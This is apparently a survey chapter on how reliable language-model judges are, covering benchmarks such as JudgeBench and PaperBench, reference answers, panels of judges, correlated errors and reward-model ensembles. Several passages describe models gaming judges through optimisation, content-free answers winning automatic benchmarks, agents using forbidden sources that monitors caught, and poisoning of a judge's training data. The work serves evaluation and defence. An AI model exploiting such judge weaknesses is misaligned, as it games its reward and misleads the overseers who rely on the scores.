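Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test that removes most superficial differences between answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each test case pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and the two have much the same style because one model wrote both. The 350 pairs cover exam knowledge (154), reasoning puzzles (98), competition maths (56) and programming (42). The judge sees each pair in both orders, and gets credit if it prefers the right answer at least once and never prefers the wrong one.

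In the original results, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when it had to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Most fine-tuned judges did much worse: Auto-J scored 36.6%, the three sizes of JudgeLM scored 25–36%, and PandaLM scored 13.1%. Models that reason at length before answering did best. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and the later o3-mini scored 80.9%.

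Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as barely better than guessing, and most of the fine-tuned judges as well below it, because they take 50% as the guessing rate. But guessing separately in each order gives only 25%, as in Singh and colleagues' tests. By that standard GPT-4o was doing something useful, and the smallest JudgeLM was not. (A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would score zero, which may explain PandaLM's result.)

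The scoring rule also gives reward models an advantage. They rate each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change which one is rated higher, and guessing would give them 50%. The five reward models in the study scored 59–64% overall, but four of them scored exactly 50% on programming.

The same study compared how well models judge problems with how well they solve them.

| Model | Overall: solves | Overall: judges | Maths: solves | Maths: judges | Programming: solves | Programming: judges |
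|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The overall figures are close, but the results vary widely by subject. All three models judged maths better than they solved it, perhaps because a wrong step is visible on the page. They judged programs much worse than they wrote them. A subtle bug is hard to find by reading, and the judges couldn't run the code.

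By early 2026, the gap between judges on JudgeBench had become very wide. Norman and colleagues found that kappas for their 21 judges ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so matching human preferences in chat is weak evidence that a judge can spot errors.

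Most judges also changed more of their verdicts on the harder test when the order of the answers changed. The median share of verdicts that changed rose from 9% to 17%, and GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%. The share fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in seven of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so those seven may do better in normal use.

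High JudgeBench scores in 2026 don't show that judges can reliably evaluate current models, because the benchmark's wrong answers were written by GPT-4o in 2024. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's own accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Some drop was inevitable, since Claude was unreliable on these questions. But a developer who uses the best available model to judge a new model of similar ability faces much the same problem. Using human labels to correct the judge's scores doesn't fully solve it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

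### Questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions that they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer. Five of the models then judged the answers without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human solution as the reference.

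The table shows kappa with the human markers when the judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | Same questions: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Same questions: its own answer as reference | Same questions: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
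| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Questions a model gets wrong may also be harder to grade for other reasons, so the best comparison is between the last three columns, which use the same questions. A correct reference restored most of the lost agreement, while the judge's own wrong answer, used as the reference, helped none of the five judges. The effect was just as clear when judges marked one answer at a time. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa rose from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with one. Krumdick and colleagues also found that the small Qwen judge with human references could beat GPT-4o without them on the same answers, so spending on references may help more than spending on a bigger judge.

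The reference answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had altered to make it wrong. Having people check a model's answer may therefore work nearly as well as having them write one. Using unchecked answers is risky, because 15 of the 40 MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or badly reasoned.

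*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a supplied reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges correctly overrule a bad reference in this way. Overruling is a fault when the reference is right, as it usually will be on a question the judge can't answer.

With a good reference answer, judging can become a simple matching task that doesn't need a large model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* checks answers against references using a small model that doesn't generate text. This method is meant to handle differences in wording that word-matching programs can't.

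### What the judge has to see

A judge can't detect some errors from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge that was given only this careful-sounding reply flagged no errors in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

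Kumar and colleagues varied the information given to the judge across seven datasets. On LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether claims match their sources, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57–0.59 without the source and 0.78–0.80 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it did far worse than the cheapest judge did with the source.

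A reference answer can't always replace the source. It helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer, but news summaries can differ widely and still be acceptable. For those, giving the judge only a correct reference summary was no better than giving it nothing extra. Giving it the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to real errors, but adding a reference summary alongside the article erased 82% of that gain. The judge presumably treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

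Long sources are a fairly small obstacle for judges. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, a judge found 98% as many errors as with the full text, and mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers fixed in advance failed, so the sizes of these effects may differ on other tasks.

### Splitting long work into a rubric

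In OpenAI's *PaperBench*, an AI agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, including the code and experiments. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so they worked with the papers' authors to split each task into a tree of requirements. The 20 trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail items, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the top is the attempt's overall result.

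A prompted judge, usually o3-mini, grades each rubric item separately. It sees the paper, the whole rubric, the item being graded and the agent's files. When the files don't all fit, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten, so it can miss something important in the rest. For items about results, it looks at the logs and output from a fresh run of the agent's code on a clean machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off hard-coded numbers as real results.

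Code that looks right to a judge is a weak sign that the replication works. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the source code, without running it, and o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge on five partial replications that people had graded item by item. Using o3-mini, the judge had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed passes and false passes) of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and cost $66 per paper. Using o1, it scored 0.84 and cost $830. They call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a person but less accurate than an expert. They don't report how often two experts agree, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the judge's errors.

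The 0.83 also can't be applied directly to the agents' scores. o3-mini, working as an agent, scored 2.6%, but an agent that achieved nothing would score about 17% if the judge wrongly passed 17% of failed items. So the judge must rarely pass items in very weak attempts, partly because a rule gives zero for all results if the agent supplies no script to run. Its errors are probably concentrated in attempts that look plausible and partly work, as the strongest candidates' attempts do. Five graded replications are too few to show whether those errors favour one candidate over another.

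Rubrics break grading into smaller decisions, but different judges can still get the same items wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench verdicts that a small classifier-like judge had got wrong. Three language-model judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some criteria are evidently badly worded or hard for every judge.

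### Agreement with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covers work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents from 44 occupations. Professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and by people, taking more than an hour per comparison. OpenAI also trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It opens the files in an isolated computing environment to judge them.

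The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The scoring makes this gap look smaller than it is. Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win or loss as 0.5, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's margin over that baseline is at most about three quarters of the experts' margin.

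The average also hides differences between models that matter when choosing one. The grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement when judging models from other companies, and did worse on capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings of self-preference. A low agreement rate doesn't by itself show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh, but either could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

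They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example because the work needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. They still recommend human experts for the final comparison. (Even the experts weren't fully blind, since some models have recognisable habits, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

Experts can disagree so much that their average score means little. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but never cited the decisive section of the law, an omission that one examiner considered nearly fatal. Three model judges scored it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the human average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score in that range. Consistent scores from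 several judges can hide a dispute about what a good answer must contain.

*PLawBench* (2026), a set of practical legal tasks, uses Gemini 3 Pro as the judge because its scores correlated best with those of three experts, who graded at least 10% of the questions. A high correlation suggests that the judge ranks answers much as the experts do, but the judge could still be lenient towards one candidate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades differed substantially from the examiners' on a Polish qualifying exam for public-procurement judges.

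*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law-exam essays, includes a useful test of whether judges reward polish. The judges receive the case, a reference solution and the essay to grade. Some of the essays are planted answers, including the solution to a different case and an answer that merely repeats the facts. The solution to a different case is good legal writing that doesn't address the question, so a judge that gives it a high score is rewarding style. Developers of other graders could easily add such controls.

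### When style changes a safety verdict

Judges also decide whether a model's answers are harmful, and developers use the results to choose the safer model. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested commonly used safety judges on the same dataset with the answers in different styles. Changing only the style raised the false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that the judge calls safe, by up to 0.24.

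That is enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of the test prompts. If the judge misses 10% of one model's harmful answers and 34% of the other's, the measured rates will be 18% and 13.2%, and the second model will look safer although the two are equal. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the judge, because models differ in style.

People can also manipulate judges deliberately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, cites a study in which systems that gave answers with no content achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks. Someone who can tamper with a fine-tuned judge's training data can also corrupt its later verdicts.

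### Why optimisation finds weaknesses

A test set measures how a judge handles typical answers, while optimisation searches for the answers the judge scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers a mistake that earns top marks. A test on 350 random answers has a 70% chance of missing the mistake. But if a model writes 1,000 answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 triggers it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that triggered the mistake, even if the model has no information about the judge.

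Hard tasks make this worse because good answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

where p is the share of all answers that are right. If half the answers are right, 95% of the accepted ones are too. If 5% are right, the figure is 51%, and if 1% are right, it is 17%. The judge hasn't changed, but on the hardest task most of what it rewards is wrong. A model trained on those verdicts gets more practice at producing convincing mistakes than at solving the problem.

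Complex tasks also make the mistakes harder to notice. People would have to check about 3,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one in 1,000. That is tedious but feasible for short factual questions. At GDPval's rate of more than an hour per comparison, it would take over 3,000 hours of professional time. Agents may also find shortcuts that the judge isn't looking for. In PaperBench, a separate monitor and human reviewers caught 10 of 646 runs using forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code.

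Revising an answer to satisfy a judge can lower its quality even without any training. Kumar and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers to instruction-following tasks using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, and further rounds lowered it more. When the model was only asked to revise, the share rose to 87%, and with a perfect list of the failures it reached 90%. Hiding the whole task is unusually severe, but the damage was nearly as large when the judge was given the user's request without the constraints. This is common in real products, where the rules are often in a system prompt that the judge isn't given.

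### Training on failed cases

An obvious fix is to collect answers that fooled the judge, label them correctly and train the judge on them. Suppose this reduces the share of answers that trigger the mistake from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Picking the best of 1,000 answers would then find one about 10% of the time instead of 63%, but picking the best of 10,000 would bring the chance back to 63%. Finding the weakness now takes ten times as many answers, which may be enough protection for a benchmark but not for a long reinforcement-learning run.

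This kind of training helped, but only partly, when Bharadwaj and colleagues penalised unwanted features and when Wolf and colleagues relabelled each new model's answers. It can also overcorrect. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models became less accurate about lists as a result.

Judges that ignore reference answers could also be overcorrected. *Judging Against the Reference* suggests fine-tuning them on cases where the reference contradicts the judge's own knowledge and the judge should follow the reference. This should help when references are reliable, but with references as poor as MT-Bench's original ones, it would also train the judge to mark correct answers as wrong.

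Training on failures is least likely to help when the judge can't do the task. It can learn from a few hundred examples that confident wording isn't evidence of correctness, but probably not how to find a bug in an unfamiliar program. Broader training can improve the judge's ability somewhat. On JudgeBench, a Llama 3.1 8B judge fine-tuned by Skywork scored 53.4%, against 40.9% for the original model, although the two may have used different prompts. For harder problems, a stronger judge, a correct reference answer or a program that runs the code helps more than further training.

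Optimising a model against a repaired judge and having people check the highest-scoring answers is a more informative test than a held-out sample of old failures, which contains only weaknesses that someone has already found. Starace and colleagues call for this sort of stress test for graders of complex work, using submissions designed to fool the judge.

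## Panels of several judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges into one. This reduces errors that members make independently, but not errors they all make, so a panel helps more when its members make different mistakes.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose n judges score the same answers, each judge's error has a standard deviation of e, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of their scores then has an error with variance

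e² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors the variance would be e²/n, so the panel is worth

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 here. If one judge's typical error is 2 points, averaging nine judges' scores reduces it to 1.5, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 1.4.

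The formula covers errors that vary from answer to answer. Judges can also share a constant bias towards one candidate, which averaging doesn't remove. If three judges overrate model B by 3, 4 and 5 points, their average overrates it by 4, and adding similar judges wouldn't reduce that error. Opposite biases do cancel, since +4 and −4 average to zero. A constant bias doesn't affect correlations calculated on that candidate's answers, so a panel with a large effective size can still pick the wrong model.

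A panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its judges share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with a simple argument. If every judge gives an answer 8 points, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 6 and every judge may have scored it 2 points too high. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, which averaging reduces. Detecting shared errors requires outside evidence, such as gold labels.

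### Three small judges against GPT-4

An early test of panels gave encouraging results. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Cohere, compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the judges marked answers right or wrong against a reference, and the panel took the majority verdict. On Arena-Hard, it averaged its members' scores. The table shows each judge's kappa with human markers on the question sets, and how well its ranking of models matched Chatbot Arena's human votes.

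| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Model ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so it was seven to eight times cheaper.

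The comparison somewhat overstates the panel's advantage. GPT-4 did badly on Natural Questions partly because of its prompt, and an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's lead over its own best member was at most 0.014 on the question sets, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better. The gain in ranking models was larger. The panel was also more consistent across candidates. On a harder version of the HotpotQA task, the gap between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across candidates, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

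### How often models make the same mistake

Verga and colleagues chose judges from different companies in the hope that their biases would differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

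Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. This matches Goel and colleagues' finding about capable models. A panel of the strongest available judges may therefore be less diverse than its list of developers suggests.

Some of this agreement has innocent causes. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so 33% is a low baseline. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a question on which all 37 models tested chose the same "wrong" option, and traces such agreement to a flaw in the test. Afrin and Shihab show that the problem is general, because random errors in the reference look exactly like errors that all the judges share.

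Shared errors still limit how accurate voting can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right.

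### The measured size of real panels

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, compared with 1.96 for five of them.

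The figure was similar on two related datasets (2.35 and 2.48) and on RewardBench (1.99). Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94 on the main dataset. By the same measure, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same quality would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on.

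These items come from a dataset built to study human disagreement, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. This can't explain all of them, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has much clearer right answers.

Larger panels add little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared how the judges' votes split with how 100 people's votes split, which matters when there is no single right answer. By that measure, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, and they project that doubling it to 64 judges would add the equivalent of at most about 0.1 people.

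These figures describe verdicts on single items. A panel with an effective size of only two judges can still rank models well if its shared errors don't favour a particular candidate, and the effective size doesn't measure whether they do.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models face a harder test, because optimisation searches for answers they overrate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a larger gold reward model standing in for people. They fine-tuned five small reward models from the same base model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the output layer's starting values and the order of the examples. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate human disagreement.

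They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

combined score = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. When the reward models chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with the noisy labels. The lowest-score and penalty rules showed no over-optimisation in this range. Plain averaging did show some when the labels were noisy, because one member's very high score can still pull up the average. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only together with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

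Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they usually picked different ones.

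One study compared ensembles of five reward models whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, the largest of these reward models chose the best of many summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the original model's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one that differed in pretraining.

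Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers did so. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. All the ensemble's members rewarded these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could prevent them.

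This matters for fine-tuned judges because the cheapest panel is several copies of one base model trained on the same labels. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, five such judges are worth about 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent judges. They would share the preferences of the model that produced the labels, and those of the base model, which reward training often fails to erase. Mixing base models such as Gemma and Llama should help more than changing the random seed, since the copies in Eisenstein and colleagues' study had all trained on samples of the same web text. But judges with different base models could still share GPT-4's preferences if they all trained on its labels.

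*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three output layers on a shared network. It performed much like three full reward models and uses less computing, but an error in the shared network affects all three outputs.

Choosing panel members from different developers doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small Qwen3 model was trained with the averaged verdicts of four evaluators as its reward: itself, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, but fell with longer training while the panel's reward kept rising.

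### Repeated samples and different models

Asking one judge the same question several times is the easiest way to get more votes, but it removes only the judge's random variation. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For each Qwen3 judge, errors in repeated samples had a correlation of at least 0.94, so five votes were worth about 1.05 independent votes. For the MiniMax judges, the correlation was around 0.7, and five votes were worth about 1.3.

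In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaging the ratings of two different models consistently beat running one model twice, especially on the size of the errors, and two cheap models often beat one expensive model. Some models score harshly and others leniently, and these differences partly cancel in an average.

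GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error of any single judge, at 0.90 points from the reference score. Adding Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the error to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as well reduced it to 0.82. All of the best panels combined models from different developers. Errors within the Claude family had correlations of up to 0.78, so a second Claude model adds little to the first. The improvements are small and probably overstated, because Apollo Research picked the best panels on the same data it used to score them. The reference scores also came from a pipeline of language models, so a panel may have scored well partly because it resembled that pipeline.

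Kohli's results look less favourable to panels, since the best single judge matched or beat the nine-member panel on every dataset. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Averaging scores on a ten-point scale can cancel one judge's harshness against another's leniency, but votes between labels can't be averaged this way. Without gold labels, a team can't find out which judge is best, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one.

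### Ways of combining the verdicts

Majority voting can correct a shared bias that averaging does not, but only if the judges make different mistakes. In the earlier example, models A and B answer 70% and 66% of questions correctly, and every judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's. Averaging the verdicts of any number of these judges gives A 69.0% and B 69.6%. With majority votes and independent errors, three judges still put B ahead, by 71.5% to 71.2%, but nine put A ahead, by 70.5% to 69.3%. If the judges all accept the same wrong answers, nine votes give the same result as one. Real panels of nine are equivalent to about two independent judges, so they are probably closer to that case.

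Weighting by reliability gives the better judges more influence. Kohli tested weights based on each judge's accuracy against gold labels, as well as the Dawid–Skene method, which needs no gold labels. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority verdicts, estimates each judge's error rates from them, uses those rates to revise the verdicts, and repeats the last two steps. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

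| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for nine independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weighting judges' votes by accuracy or by Dawid–Skene estimates of reliability doesn't make much difference. On MNLI, the main dataset, the judges' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, so accuracy weights rarely overturn a majority. Dawid–Skene estimates reliability from agreement, so it can overrate judges that make the same errors. A method that gives less weight to judges with correlated errors did better on RewardBench but worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

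Afrin and Shihab reached a similar result when judges picked the best of 32 answers to maths problems. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 10.8% for the lowest-score rule. With only 120 test problems, all of these differences could be due to chance. All three percentages were low because the model that wrote the answers was very weak. Five judges selected correct answers slightly more often than single judges on average, and they overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less.

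A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if every judge does. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests this rule on database queries, which the researchers ran to check whether they were correct. If three independent judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, a unanimous panel accepts 0.8% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. The protection is much weaker when the judges make the same errors. The rule suits cases where accepting a bad answer does far more harm than rejecting a good one, such as when generated code will be run.

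Another approach gives each judge one criterion. In *JurEE not Judges*, Nasrabadi (2024) sorted messages to a bank's chatbot into six categories, such as harmful content, complaints and attempts to attack the system. Asking GPT-3.5 about one category at a time raised its F1 score from 0.54 to 0.61. Adding a few worked examples to a single prompt raised it to 0.67 without the extra calls.

JurEE uses small encoders (models like DeBERTa that don't generate text). It reached an F1 of 0.92 after training on about 41,000 examples. The training seems to explain this score more than the panel does. Six separate small encoders scored 0.89, a single small encoder scored 0.88 and ran about 30 times faster, and a larger single one scored 0.91. The test messages came from the same sources as the training data, and sorting customers' messages is easier than judging open-ended answers. But for narrow checks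 that run very often, a small specialised encoder is a cheap option.

Using a separate judge for each criterion doesn't make the judgments independent if every judge is the same model, as the near-identical ratings for correctness and style on Arena-Hard suggest.

In a debate, judges see each other's arguments and can change their verdicts. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds on LLMBar. The pair of Qwen3 4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 improved by 24 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%, but this was no better than using GLM-5.1 alone, which scored 90.0%. Pairs from the same family and pairs of strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5 points. Even these gains are uncertain, because the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often that happened.

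### Choosing members when candidates are related to them

A panel reduces the effect of a judge's preference for its own model family but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges overrates a related candidate by 6 points and the others are neutral, the average overrates it by 2. If two of the three share the preference, the average overrates it by 4. A 2-point error hardly matters when the candidates are 10 points apart, but it can decide a close comparison.

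The safest choice is to leave out every judge related to any candidate, including any judge that wrote a candidate's training data. When the candidates come from all the major developers, this may leave no good judges. A team can then compare candidates in pairs and drop the judges related to either one, so that the same judges assess both answers. Dropping a judge only for the candidates related to it is a mistake in pointwise judging. If one judge on a panel of three scores a point lower than the other two, dropping it for a related candidate raises that candidate's average by a third of a point.

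Developers' names are only a rough guide to which judges behave similarly. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges. Removing Gemini from the panel of nine raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

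It is better to measure the correlations between judges on answers with gold labels and replace judges that duplicate one another. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and one measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, even though the removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

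A panel can also underrate a candidate that is better than its members. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, the judge overrated weaker models, particularly those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. A panel without a correct reference answer has the same problem on questions that most of its members get wrong, and the strongest candidate is the most likely to lose points on them.

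## How to audit a judge for bias

A bias audit is a planned set of tests that measures a judge's errors before anyone relies on its scores. Panels of judges need an audit as much as single judges do, because their members can share errors that you can't detect from their scores.

An audit starts by defining the decision the judge will inform, including which candidate models it will compare, on which tasks, and how small a gap would change the choice. A team that would switch models for a 2-point gain needs an audit that can detect a 2-point bias between those models, while one that only wants to discard the worst tenth of its training examples can tolerate a much larger bias. The test answers should come from the candidates where possible, since most public test sets contain answers from older models.

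### Repeating identical inputs

The easiest test is to give the judge the same input several times and count how often its verdict stays the same. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies, including *Rating Roulette* (2025), in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

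A judge can give the same verdict every time even when the decision is close. At temperature 0, a judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.51 always picks A, just as it would at 0.99. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the related point that final scores and verdicts give limited insight into a judge's stability. The underlying probabilities would help show how close a verdict was, but most commercial providers don't expose them.

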